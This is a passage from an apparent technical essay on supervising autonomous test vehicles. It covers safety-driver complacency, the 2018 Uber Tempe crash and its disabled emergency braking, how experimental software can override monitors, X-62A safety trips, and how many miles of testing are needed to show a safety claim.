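2. It fails fairly often but mostly works. The driver stays attentive because another failure is likely within seconds or minutes. The main limits are the driver's skill and eventual tiredness.
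3. It fails infrequently. The driver's attention drifts, but failures are still common enough to be a serious danger.
4. It fails very rarely and detects most of its own failures. Even a fairly inattentive driver may be good enough if the car gives early warning.
5. It almost never fails. The driver is there in case this belief is wrong, and it is hard to know how well the driver would respond.

The third region is the most dangerous. Koopman and Osyk illustrate it with two hypothetical curves, in which the test car stays safer than a human driver throughout development under stronger supervision but is less safe for part of it under weaker supervision. The numbers in the next table are also hypothetical and show how the effect could arise in a car without a monitor. In the earlier worked example, missed errors could cause up to 1.5 crashes per million miles before the car became less safe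 than a human driver.

| Dangerous errors per million miles | Highest acceptable miss rate | Weaker supervision: miss rate | Resulting crashes | Stronger supervision: miss rate | Resulting crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.5% | 5% | 5 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 15% | 12% | 1.2 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 1 | Any | 50% | 0.5 | 30% | 0.3 |

With weaker supervision, the driver's miss rate rises by a factor of 50 between the first row and the second, while the software's error rate falls by a factor of 10, so crashes from missed errors increase fivefold. Better software makes the car more dangerous whenever the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. A developer who sees fewer errors and relaxes the rules for safety drivers could cause this, so Koopman and Osyk want stricter supervision as the software moves from the second region to the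 third.

### Evidence for the curves

An early trial at Google supports the idea that reliable automation makes people careless. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues) describes how employees from outside the project, given two hours of training, supervised a motorway driving system in 2012 and 2013. Although they knew that cameras were recording them, some fell asleep, and by the end every participant had shown clear inattention. Careless behaviour occurred in 66 per cent of sessions longer than 30 minutes and 11 per cent of those under 15 minutes.

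These employees were not professional safety drivers, and the figures count careless behaviour, not missed errors. But training may not remove the problem. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, researchers have known since about 1950 that even trained operators struggle to pay attention to boring tasks. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) reports that both were more pronounced at that level of automation in a test-track experiment that recorded drivers' brain activity. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) cites earlier studies in which signs of fatigue could appear after only 15 minutes of automated driving.

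When the software is good, a safety driver rarely has to act. In 2019 Waymo's test cars drove 1.45 million miles in California and recorded 110 disengagements, or one every 13,182 miles, according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*. At an average of 25 mph, a driver would wait about 530 hours for one, or roughly three months of full-time work. Drivers may take over more often, because California counts only failures and takeovers that safety required.

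Frequent failures appear to have the opposite effect. The website Visual Expert describes a simulator experiment by Fu, Johns and colleagues (2020) in which the automation detected most crossing pedestrians but missed some. Its supervisors stayed alert, reacted quickly, braked hard and avoided collisions. This result fits Koopman and Osyk's second region.

Dixit and colleagues provide a partial test with real safety drivers. As companies accumulated miles, their drivers took slightly longer to respond to alarms. The correlation was 0.12 at Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 at Google, so mileage accounted for only about 1.5 and 2.6 per cent of the variation in response times. Dixit and colleagues attribute the change to growing trust. They also found that drivers chose to take over more often in months when the software disengaged itself more often, which they also attribute to trust. Difficult roads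 or a bad software version could produce the same pattern, since either would give both the software and the driver more reasons to disengage.

These studies support the direction of the curves, but none measures how often trained drivers miss silent errors at each stage of development. So we don't know how deep the dangerous region is, or whether a well-run test programme has one.

### What a monitor does to the driver

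A monitor can help the driver by warning them, but it may also encourage them to rely on it. In the worked example with a monitor, it misses only 10 dangerous errors per million miles. At 25 mph, a driver would encounter one of these about every 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. In that time, the driver would also see the monitor handle about 100 other errors, and that experience would give them good reason to trust it but would not prepare them well for the error it misses.

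Whether this reliance cancels the benefit depends on how good the monitor is. Leaving aside false interventions, adding a monitor helps only if:

monitor's miss rate × driver's miss rate on the errors that remain < driver's miss rate without a monitor

Suppose that a driver without a monitor misses 10 per cent of dangerous errors. A monitor that misses 1 per cent would be worth having even if the driver then stopped paying attention. But the learned monitor that Cheng and colleagues tested failed to give a sustained warning before 67 per cent of motorway crashes at its stricter setting. If the driver missed 15 per cent or more of the errors that such a monitor missed, the monitor would bring no benefit. Even a driver who did not rely on the monitor could miss that many, because those errors are harder to catch.

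Even with a good monitor, a vehicle with an inattentive safety driver can crash more often than one driven by an unassisted human. In the worked example, a vehicle with the 1 per cent monitor and no help from the driver crashes 12.5 times per million miles, about three times as often as a human driver.

Developers can reduce reliance on the monitor by changing when it acts. If it brakes only at the last safe moment, the driver has the first chance to correct most errors and gets regular practice, but the safety margin is smaller when the driver does nothing. The experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests that developers could also show drivers the monitor's failures on a closed track so that they know what it misses. Fu and colleagues tested people supervising imperfect automation, not a separate monitor, so this is only an extrapolation.

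*Safety Drivers for Robocars* proposes a more specific warning, in which the car makes a sound whenever its software dismisses something as a sensor error. The sound would draw the driver's attention to a decision that may be wrong before the car does anything visibly unusual. The essay also warns that a separate collision alarm could sound too often, or encourage drivers to look away because they expect it to alert them.

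### Selection, training and oversight

AVSC sets out the most detailed public programme for choosing and training safety drivers. Candidates need at least three years of driving experience and no serious traffic violation in the past three years, and must pass a drug test and a background check. Interviewers look for people who are interested in new technology but expect it to fail. Training starts with evasive manoeuvres and other manual driving on a closed course. Trainees then learn what the car's sensors can and cannot detect, and practise taking over when instructors introduce faults. They must pass written and practical tests before they supervise the software on public roads, and AVSC recommends refresher courses and further tests after that.

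This programme makes sense, but AVSC gives no measurement of how much it reduces missed errors. Google's drivers also had formal training, including a rain simulator, but the California records show only that they responded to alarms at a normal speed. The two-hour course in Google's early trial was not enough to keep people attentive.

The evidence on breaks has a similar gap. AVSC's baseline is a 15-minute break every two hours, but in Google's trial careless behaviour was common after 30 minutes. AVSC acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for safety drivers, and refers to the limits for pilots, lorry drivers and railway staff, which range from 8 to 12 hours. Those jobs have different demands. For example, an airline pilot supervising an autopilot usually has far more time to respond than a safety driver in city traffic.

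Favaro and colleagues report that drivers in Waymo's programme rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale. Drivers who rate themselves 6 or above should consider an extra break and rate themselves again after it. However, Favaro and colleagues also report that attention can fall well before a person feels sleepy, so a driver could honestly report being alert and still miss an error.

Cameras can catch some of these lapses. AVSC recommends monitoring the driver's alertness, gaze, head position and hands, either with immediate warnings or by reviewing recordings later. Recording alone did not prevent lapses in Google's trial, where participants fell asleep knowing they were on camera. An immediate warning should work better against sleep and phone use. It is less useful against a driver who looks at the road without thinking about it, because that driver can see a hazard without realizing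 that the software will fail to respond.

AVSC recommends a second person in the car during early testing, and the safety driver in the Tempe crash was alone. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* argues that a colleague makes the work less boring and can watch the road while the driver rests for a few seconds. Favaro and colleagues found that the second person, sitting beside the driver, can't see the driver's face clearly and may be busy with other tasks. They also found that drivers were reluctant to report a colleague, felt pressure not to admit tiredness, and sometimes assumed all was well until the other person spoke up. These findings come from early investigations and listening sessions, so they show how a second person can fail but not how often. Waymo treats the second person as one protection among several, and allows qualified drivers to work alone with certain software versions.

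Planting errors would measure the miss rate directly. If a driver or a group of drivers corrects 19 representative errors in a row, that shows with 95 per cent confidence that their miss rate is no higher than 15 per cent. This is the limit in the worked example for drivers working with a good monitor. Without a monitor, the limit is 0.15 per cent, and showing that would take almost 2,000 corrections in a row.

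AVSC says testers should never plant such faults on public roads, where a missed one could kill somebody. On a closed course or in a simulator, drivers may expect trouble and pay more attention than usual. A fairer test would hide a few faults in many hours of ordinary driving, but that would be slow and expensive. Waymo's framework instead includes notifications and small tasks during the drive. A quick answer to a prompt shows that the driver is awake, but not that the driver would have noticed a pedestrian the software had missed.

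### What the standards require

AVSC's practice is voluntary and covers software intended for Levels 4 and 5. It requires written company policies on working hours and breaks, but sets no limit on how many errors a driver may miss. SAE included material from the practice when it revised its J3018 guideline in December 2020. The guideline advises companies to keep auditable records and enough data to investigate a crash. The corresponding British document is PAS 1884, a specification for safety drivers in road trials from the British Standards Institution (BSI).

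Favaro and colleagues criticise both the SAE and the BSI documents for mentioning fatigue only briefly. They also question SAE's suggestion that drivers of late-stage prototypes may not need the same specialised training as drivers of early ones. A late-stage prototype needs less help, so the driver has less to do. If Koopman and Osyk are right, a company that followed SAE's suggestion might reduce training just as supervision became harder.

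Companies also differ in who checks that drivers are competent. According to AVSC, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited how the developer Argo AI selected, trained and supervised its test drivers in 2021. In a British trial led by the research organisation TRL, the developer StreetDrone approved the drivers itself. An outside audit is more independent, but it mainly shows that a company follows its procedures. To support a claim about safety, the auditor would also need evidence of how often drivers miss errors.

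### The comparison with driving instructors

*Safety Drivers for Robocars* makes the best case that trained people are sufficient protection. Society already lets unskilled teenagers drive on public roads with an instructor, who often has a second brake pedal, because nobody can learn to drive only in a car park. A test car offers a larger benefit, since each lesson improves the whole fleet. A developer can also measure how often the car needs help and how often safety drivers fail to give it. If the crash rate is no higher than an ordinary driver's, the test endangers the public no more than a delivery driver does.

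The instructor comparison fits Koopman and Osyk's second region best. Learners make frequent mistakes of familiar kinds, and lessons are short, so the instructor has good reason to stay attentive. Software, however, can drive well for weeks and then make a mistake that no human would make. The essay accepts much of this. It says that supervising a test car is harder than instructing because it goes on for so long, and that there may be a "valley of danger" in which software is good enough to make even professionals complacent. It proposes better monitoring and more two-person crews.

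The essay is less convincing when it claims that the car and driver should make reasonably independent errors, or even that each should tend to do well where the other does badly. The argument is that complex situations are hard for software but make drivers more careful. That may be true at a busy junction, but probably not on a quiet, unlit road, where the driver is relaxed and a pedestrian is hard for both car and driver to see.

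The argument from measurement is sound, but it needs more data than early test programmes had. Google's drivers prevented 13 collisions in 424,331 miles, according to simulations, which is about 31 dangerous errors per million miles. If missed errors can be allowed to cause at most 1.5 crashes per million miles, as in the worked example, the drivers could miss about 5 per cent. No crash in that period was the test car's fault, so they apparently caught all 13. That is a good record, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence it is also consistent with a miss rate as high as 21 per cent. Showing a rate below 5 per cent would take about 60 catches without a miss, or roughly 2 million miles at the same error rate, and the software would have changed many times by then.

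## When experimental software overrides the monitor or the driver

The calculations so far assume that the monitor and the safety driver are free to act. In a test car this may not be true, because engineers sometimes give the experimental software, or the person testing it, the power to cancel, delay or replace a command from one of the protections. This can happen in five ways:

1. Engaging the experimental software switches the monitor off.
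2. The software delays or suppresses emergency braking.
3. The software and the monitor send rival commands, and no rule decides which one the car obeys.
4. A tester loosens the monitor's limits.
5. The software resists the driver's takeover, or gets the car into danger faster than the driver can take over.

An override differs from a miss because the monitor or driver may be performing perfectly. A monitor that corrects 99 per cent of dangerous errors on a test track corrects none if it loses its connection to the brakes.

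### The Tempe crash

The best-documented example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber had installed its experimental software in a Volvo XC90. Just before 10 p.m., the car was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route with one safety driver aboard, and the software had been driving for 19 minutes. The road was dry and had street lights. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit, when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road ahead, where there was no crosswalk.

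| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the pedestrian | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
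| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Directly ahead, with no room left to steer around it; a one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The pause ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The safety driver turns the wheel, which disengages the software |

The car was slowing slightly before the impact only because it was approaching a right turn. The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit the pedestrian.

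The software detected the pedestrian from over 100 metres away but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use her past movement to predict that she was crossing. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's safety drivers said that they regularly met people who did. A monitor and a safety driver are there to correct dangerous errors like these.

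The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. Her last look down began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds. She had completed three weeks of training, supervised the software on this route 73 times and received an award for her performance.

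NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In a test at the same time of night, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague standing at the roadside from 194 metres away. This test alone would overstate what a safety driver could see, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. But NTSB's estimate also allows for the bend before the crash site.

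### Why Volvo's brakes were off

The XC90 came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. These systems worked when a person drove the car manually but shut down whenever Uber's software drove, which left the unproven software without that monitor.

Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for turning off Volvo's emergency braking. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to choose between commands from Volvo's emergency braking and commands from Uber's software.

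Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on, varying the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle slightly and assuming that the driver did nothing. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 versions the car missed the pedestrian, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

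The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, that the system recognised the danger once the pedestrian was fully in view at 50 metres, and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Real sensors would probably do worse at night. The carmaker's stated limit for pedestrian detection was 43 mph, and the car was travelling at 43 to 44 mph when the brakes would have come on. In European safety tests, another Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided an adult pedestrian only at speeds up to 37 mph. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, re-created the crash on a closed course at the correct speed, using a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

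The system would therefore probably have helped, but 17 out of 20 is its success rate only for variations on one crash, in which the pedestrian was in plain view. Across the real crashes in the PARTS data, pedestrian emergency braking helped much less often.

The warning alone might also have been enough. The car needed about 22 metres to stop from 44 mph at the 0.92 g of braking that police measured at the site. A driver who heard a warning at 50 metres and braked fully within about 1.4 seconds would have stopped in time. Test drivers in manufacturers' records reacted faster than that on average, but participants in published experiments were much slower. A driver watching a television show may respond more like the experiment participants.

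In *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality*, Koopman warns against overemphasizing the disabled emergency braking. He accepts that it would have improved the odds, but argues that avoiding the pedestrian was the safety driver's job and that a company with a poor safety culture will eventually have another fatal crash whichever features are on.

This is a good argument against treating the monitor as a complete solution, but the monitor still matters because the combined miss rate is the driver's miss rate multiplied by the monitor's. Uber had also weakened its supervision of the driver. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and its managers rarely checked recordings from the cameras that filmed the drivers. Because the driver was distracted and there was no monitor, nothing was left to correct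 the software's error.

### The one-second pause

Uber's software had its own emergency braking function, but engineers had restricted it because they worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² each second, the software delayed braking for one second. During that second, it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, while the safety driver was supposed to take over. The software did not alert the driver when the delay began.

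After the pause, the software braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within those limits, not just to make it less severe. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began slowing the vehicle gradually.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began, and it covered almost 19 of those metres during the pause. Stopping within 22 metres would have required braking at about 8.4 m/s², which was above the software's limit but below the 9 m/s² that the tyres could deliver on that road. If the brakes had reached full force at once, the car could have stopped just short of the point of impact.

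Removing the pause alone would have made little difference, because the software was limited in how quickly it could increase braking and needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². If it had started braking at once within its old limits, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39. If braking could have increased four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

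Volvo's system was already off, so the pause delayed only the software's own response. It relied on the driver to act when the driver had no sign that anything was wrong, so the design worked only if the driver was already watching the pedestrian. The driver's lapses and the failures of the emergency braking were therefore not independent, because the software was designed to delay braking on the assumption that the driver would not have a lapse.

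### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with several changes:

- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's software drove. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency.
- The two companies agreed which system had priority if both ordered emergency braking. The answer depended on the circumstances.
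- Uber shortened the one-second pause in stages and then removed it. The software could now brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, even if it could not prevent one.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions when it changed the label, and it allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.
- Each car carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds.

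Changing the radar frequency and agreeing on a rule for the brakes resolved the original conflict between the two systems and allowed the monitor to stay on.

Uber also simulated the crash with newer software. It correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it, which prevented the crash. Better perception would therefore have helped much more than removing the pause. But Uber's engineers knew the details of this crash when they wrote the new software, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

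The company reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause. This is encouraging, but the result covers only speeds up to 25 mph. A car at 45 mph needs more than three times the distance to stop, so the software has to start braking when objects are further away and harder to identify. False alarms could be both more common and more dangerous at that speed.

### How often an override can happen

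The worked example gave 3.5 crashes per million miles, one from missed errors and 2.5 from everything else, against a benchmark of 4.

Now let s be the share of the monitor's corrections that an override defeats. The monitor fails to stop an error if it misses the error, or if it responds but an override cancels the response:

Crash rate = E × d × [m + s × (1 − m)] + F + O

With the numbers from the example, this becomes:

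Crash rate = 1,000 × 0.1 × [0.01 + 0.99s] + 2.5 = 3.5 + 99s

If the monitor is off for 1 per cent of miles, and errors are spread evenly over the distance, s is 0.01 and the total is about 4.5, which makes the combined system less safe than an unassisted human driver. The two are equally safe when s is 0.5 divided by 99, or about 0.5 per cent. For the combined system to be at least as safe, overrides can defeat no more than about 1 in 200 of the monitor's corrections.

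The same limit applies whether the monitor is off, slow to act or overridden by another command. If the monitor is always on, but the software can delay it enough that one correction in ten comes too late, the total is 13.4 crashes per million miles, over three times the benchmark.

The safety claim depends on the share of errors that an override affects, which may be much larger than the share of miles. Testers have most reason to turn off a monitor where it intervenes often, such as in dense city traffic, and the software may make more errors there too. If the monitor is off for only 0.2 per cent of miles and the software makes errors five times as often on those miles, the override affects about 1 per cent of errors and the claim fails.

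A driver who knows that the monitor is off may pay more attention, but one who has come to rely on it and does not know that it is off may miss more errors. If the driver misses 30 per cent of the errors during the 1 per cent of miles without a monitor, the total rises to about 6.5.

Overrides also weaken Littlewood and Rushby's bound, because even a perfect monitor gives no protection if the complex system can switch it off. The risk of an override then belongs in k, their allowance for common faults, and proving the monitor's logic correct cannot reduce it.

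### Keeping authority outside the software

EDGAR, a research van in Munich, has four driving modes. Karle and colleagues distinguish them partly by what the experimental computers can physically access. In the first mode, the van is an ordinary Volkswagen, because the added computers have no power and no connection to the vehicle's original sensors or controls. In the second, the computers run and record data, but an electronic separation keeps them from steering, braking or accelerating, so a person can drive while the software calculates what it would have done.

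The experimental software drives only in the other two modes, the capped mode for public roads and the high-dynamic mode for test areas. The first two modes give the best protection, because a programming error cannot easily get past a missing connection. A tester could loosen the limits on a public road by choosing the high-dynamic mode there or forgetting to switch back from it. A written rule against this depends on people remembering it, whereas a lock could prevent the mistake. Uber's car already had similar locks. A driver could engage the software only on routes that the company had mapped, and undoing the seat belt disengaged it. Uber could have used the same kind of lock to stop the software from driving when the emergency braking was off.

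Limiting what the software can do also gives the driver more time to react. Suppose the software suddenly steers towards the next lane and the car will hit something once it has moved 1.5 metres sideways. At a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², this takes less than 0.9 seconds, barely longer than the average of 0.83 seconds that Google's test drivers needed to respond to an alarm. A driver who has to notice the swerve without an alarm will probably be too late. If the car limits sideways acceleration to 1 m/s², the driver has 1.7 seconds. However, the same limit would prevent the software from swerving to avoid a pedestrian, so the developer has to choose which risk to reduce.

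The US Air Force has used this approach for longer. Its X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that experimental software can fly. According to The Air Current, an aviation publication, a system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Engineers first proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they installed artificial intelligence in the aircraft in 2022.

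DARPA (2023), the American military's research agency, reported that four organisations flew different algorithms on the aircraft with a safety pilot aboard. Kohler (2024) reported in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The safety pilots could disengage the software independently but never had to during the practice dogfights. Stahl and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for cars, in which the software can change quickly because the monitor stays the same.

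The record is short, though. Even if all 21 flights had included a dogfight, having no interventions is statistically consistent with needing one on up to 13 per cent of flights. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, described the tests as no riskier than normal F-16 flying. A car developer would like to make a similar claim, but Gray's is an expert's judgement about each planned test, not a comparison of accident rates.

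*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) explains why a safety pilot can supervise experimental software in the air. It analyses a proposed test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with another. The software would be allowed to use only part of what the aircraft can safely do, so the safety pilot would have room to recover after the software crossed a limit. The test would take place in daylight and good weather, and if a third aircraft came near, the safety pilot would take over until it had gone.

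A car on a public road has much less room than the X-62A, and its operators cannot clear away other traffic. The X-62A's limits also concern quantities such as speed, roll and load, which instruments measure directly, whereas a car's monitor must infer whether a pedestrian is ahead. The X-62A's order of authority does carry over to cars. Its experimental software cannot change the safety trips, and its safety pilot has the final say.

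Engineers can also use their analysis to look for overrides before a test. For each command, they ask what would happen if it were given when it shouldn't be, not given when it should be, given too early or too late, or stopped too soon or continued too long. For the Uber car, these questions would have drawn attention to braking that never came because Volvo's system was off, and to braking that came too late because of the pause. Hobbs and colleagues also draw a diagram that places controllers with more authority above those with less. Two controllers on the same level can be a sign that nobody has decided what happens when their commands conflict. Volvo's emergency braking and Uber's software would have been on the same level.

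### Crashes caused by a monitor with the final say

The strongest reason to let the software override the monitor is that monitors make mistakes. Uber introduced its pause to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to nonexistent dangers.

False interventions cause crashes, which the formula includes in F. In the worked example, the monitor has final authority, and crashes from its false interventions are part of the 0.5 crashes per million miles. That figure could double before the total reached the benchmark. Without the monitor, missed errors would cause 100 crashes instead of one. A monitor would have to be very bad to do more harm than it prevents, but a developer still has to show that F is low enough to meet the benchmark.

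The same calculation can help decide whether the monitor should pause before braking. Suppose a one-second pause halves the crashes caused by false interventions, from 0.5 to 0.25. The benefit disappears if the pause makes more than about 1 in 400 of the monitor's corrections come too late. At 44 mph a car travels almost 20 metres in a second, so far more corrections than that would probably come too late. The pause might be justified if false alarms were much more frequent or the software were much better, but the developer would have to measure both how many crashes it prevents and how many corrections it makes too late.

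A better answer is to make each false intervention less harmful. The collision avoidance system for F-16s that prevents them from flying into the ground had a "do no harm" requirement, under which an automatic recovery must not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a safety system on the X-62A that intervenes gradually. It mixes the pilot's command with a safe backup manoeuvre:

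Command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−βh)

Here h measures how far inside its limits the aircraft would stay if it started the backup manoeuvre now, and β sets how early the system begins to intervene. The backup manoeuvre supplies 5 per cent of the command when βh is 3, 37 per cent when βh is 1, and all of it when no margin remains.

In September 2024 a pilot tried to break the limits in a series of tests, and the system passed all 14 of them. It kept the aircraft between an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, although the pilot tried to fly through both. In another test the aircraft exceeded its load limit by a fraction of a g, because it took a moment to respond to the corrected command. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model of the aircraft that ignores wind.

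A car could use the same idea by braking lightly when a danger is possible and harder as it becomes more certain. A false alarm would then usually cause a slight slowdown instead of an emergency stop. This works best when danger builds over several seconds, as when the car gains on slower traffic. If a child runs out from behind a parked van, the safety margin disappears almost at once, so even a gradual monitor has to brake suddenly.

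Developers can also count false interventions before they connect the monitor to the brakes. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2015 flight test in which a collision avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, while the safety pilot provided the protection. If a car company did this while experimental software was driving, the monitor could not intervene, so it would be safer to have a person drive, as in EDGAR's recording mode. The recordings would show how often the monitor would have braked needlessly, but not how the drivers behind would have reacted.

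### The driver's power to cancel

Taking authority away from the software doesn't settle whether the safety driver should be able to cancel the monitor's commands. A person can often recognise a false alarm, and Hobbs and colleagues give their safety pilot final authority. But a correct intervention can feel wrong. Gray said of the X-62A's safety trips that a pilot almost has to "take a breath", because at first things still seem to be getting worse. A driver has no time to do that and may cancel an emergency stop before seeing the reason for it.

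In the worked example, the monitor correctly intervenes 990 times per million miles. Suppose the car crashes every time the driver wrongly cancels one of these interventions, since the driver has just decided there is no danger. Letting the driver cancel interventions could prevent at most the 0.5 crashes per million miles that false interventions cause. It would therefore do more harm than good if drivers wrongly cancelled more than about 1 in 2,000 correct interventions. This limit is ten times as strict as the one for overrides by the software, because the driver can still prevent a crash after the software overrides the monitor.

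The driver should therefore always be able to brake harder or steer away from danger, but should have to take a deliberate action to release brakes that the monitor has applied. A startled driver's light touch on the accelerator should not release them. On a motorway, this requirement could delay the driver in correcting a false emergency stop, so the right design may depend on the operating conditions.

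### What an assessment has to establish

Sumwalt (2019), then chairman of the NTSB, told the US Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that it may not be immediately clear who controls a test vehicle, or whether the computer and the human share control. He was mainly concerned with which authorities should regulate such tests, but the developer also has to settle who has control before anyone can calculate a crash rate. To use the formula, the developer must either rule out each possible override by design or measure how often it happens and include it in s.

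The monitor has to be working whenever the experimental software drives. The car should not engage the software if the monitor is off or faulty. If the monitor fails on the road, the car should warn the driver and begin a safe handover or stop. The developer also has to check that the test equipment does not disturb the monitor's sensors, since radar interference can disable the monitor even when it is switched on.

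The software's commands should reach the brakes and steering only through the monitor, as in the race car that Stahl and colleagues describe. A setting inside the experimental software to stop it from overriding the monitor is much weaker protection, because engineers expect that software to be the faulty part.

When two systems can give commands, the developer needs a rule for each kind of conflict. If both command braking, the car can apply the stronger command, although it will then also brake for either system's false alarms. Braking and steering are harder to reconcile. In Tempe, Uber's software was planning to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before the impact, and Volvo's system would have started to brake a tenth of a second later. Hard braking uses up tyre grip needed for turning, so attempting both might have achieved neither. A rule that depends on the circumstances, like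 the one Uber and Volvo adopted, needs testing in each of them.

Any change to the monitor's limits makes it a different monitor. If a tester loosens them to stop needless braking and the miss rate rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the total in the worked example rises from 3.5 to 4.5, unless the change also prevents enough crashes from false interventions to offset the increase. The person who runs the test should not be able to make such a change alone, and the car should record which limits were in force. Stricter limits are not always safer. Uber limited how quickly its software could increase braking, to prevent violent manoeuvres, and raising that limit made the car better able to stop.

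The driver's controls must also work when the experimental software has crashed or is sending the opposite command. A developer can test this on a closed track by making the software steer or accelerate against the driver. The test should start from the most extreme manoeuvre that the limits allow, because a driver who can overpower the software in gentle driving may still react too late when it swerves suddenly.

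A car can continuously record whether its monitor is on, so a developer can know exactly how many miles it drove without one. Delayed or overridden corrections are harder to count, because they can occur only when the monitor issues a correction. To show with 95 per cent confidence that overrides defeat fewer than 1 in 200 corrections, the developer would need about 600 corrections with none defeated. In the worked example, that would take roughly 600,000 miles on the road, though staged errors on a track could provide many of the corrections sooner. If the protection depends on code inside the experimental software, the developer has to repeat the test whenever that code changes, whereas a physical separation between the software and the brakes does not need retesting for every new version.

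## How much driving would show the claim, and what an update does to it

A developer could put the combined system on the road and count its crashes instead of testing the software, monitor and driver separately. The count includes crashes of every kind, so the developer doesn't have to assume anything about how the three parts fail together. But this method takes a lot of driving, because crashes are rare and the software keeps changing.

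### Miles without a crash

Suppose a car has r crashes per mile, and every mile carries the same risk whatever happened on the miles before. The chance of driving n miles without a crash is then:

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car's crash rate is below r, the developer needs a clean run so long that a car with rate r would have had only a 5 per cent chance of it. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3:

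n ≈ 3 / r

The car therefore has to drive about three times the average distance between human drivers' crashes without crashing. In the IIHS study, human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one every 246,000 miles, so a test car would need to drive about 740,000 miles without one. A car no safer than a human driver would pass this test at most one time in 20. This does not mean that a car that passes is 95 per cent likely to be safer than a human driver.

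Deaths are far rarer. An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025 over roughly 3.3 trillion miles of driving, a rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate, the car would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, made this kind of calculation well known. It used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles, which a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover.

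A crash during the test does not rule out the claim, but it makes the test longer. The table gives the miles needed for 95 per cent confidence, in millions.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | No events | One event | Five events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 4.06 | 0.74 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Crash with an injury | 1.49 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Death | 0.011 | 270 | 430 | 950 |

A test car will have some crashes, if only because other drivers run into it. In the worked example, the combined system has 3.5 crashes per million miles and the human driver has 4. At 3.5, the car has only a 7 per cent chance of driving 750,000 miles without a crash. If the developer allows for crashes, the car must drive about 40 million miles for an even chance of showing that 3.5 is better than 4, and about 95 million for an 80 per cent chance. These distances make a small advantage hard to show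 by road testing, but a car with half the human crash rate would need only about 5 million miles for the same 80 per cent chance.

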